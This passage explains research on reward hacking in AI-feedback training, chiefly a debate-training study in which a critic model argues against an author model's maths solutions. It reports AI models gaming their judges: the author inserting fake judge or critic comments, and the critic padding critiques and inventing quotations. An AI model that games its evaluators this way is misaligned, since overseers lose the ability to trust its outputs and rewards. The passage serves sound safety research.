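Wang and colleagues also found that hacking started earlier when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. This makes the most natural tricks hard to catch. If good memos tend to contain tables and the judge overrates tables, the model will start adding more tables early in training, and for a while that will look like improvement.

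### Training a critic alongside the author

Better rubrics and monitors leave the judge to assess each answer alone. Training could also include a critic who points out the author's tricks. Elasky and colleagues had tested critics without training either side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained author and critic together. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward.)

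The researchers used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Each problem has a known answer, which they used to measure accuracy but not to set the reward. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acted as both author and critic. The author solved a problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The author's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. With ordinary AI feedback, the same judge saw only the author's solution.

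| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads the critic | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on the known answers, although that amounts to only two percentage points. The more important result is that, with the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, while the author's reward kept rising. The author had learned to add comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

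When trained with the critic, the author showed none of these impersonation tricks late in training, and its accuracy stayed close to its peak. This would be valuable for soft answers, where nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training. Part of the difference may come from slower learning, because debate training used a learning rate four times lower and devoted only half of each batch to the author's solutions.

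The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add some restriction of this kind. But a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

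Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct by late in training. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured objections. Some of its objections pointed out steps that the author had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge that had to respond in under fifty words without reasoning first. Against that judge, the critic regularly invented quotations. Letting the author reply raised accuracy with the weaker judge nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found without training.

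Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment, also in mathematics, with less encouraging results. In that experiment, by Wells and colleagues (2026), the author became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. The two experiments used different models and problems, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

Kenton and colleagues warn that debate training may work differently on value judgments and other questions without a verifiable answer. These questions have no calculation to redo, so a critic rewarded for winning would learn to use whichever arguments the judge finds most persuasive, as would the answer's author.

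Using people as judges doesn't solve this. Kenton and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human approval can encourage a model to write convincing but factually flawed answers. If a council rated memos by how persuasive it found them and sent the ratings to the developer for training, the mistakes in later memos could become harder to notice. Kenton and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who observed that models that learn to exploit their rewards can become misaligned in other ways.
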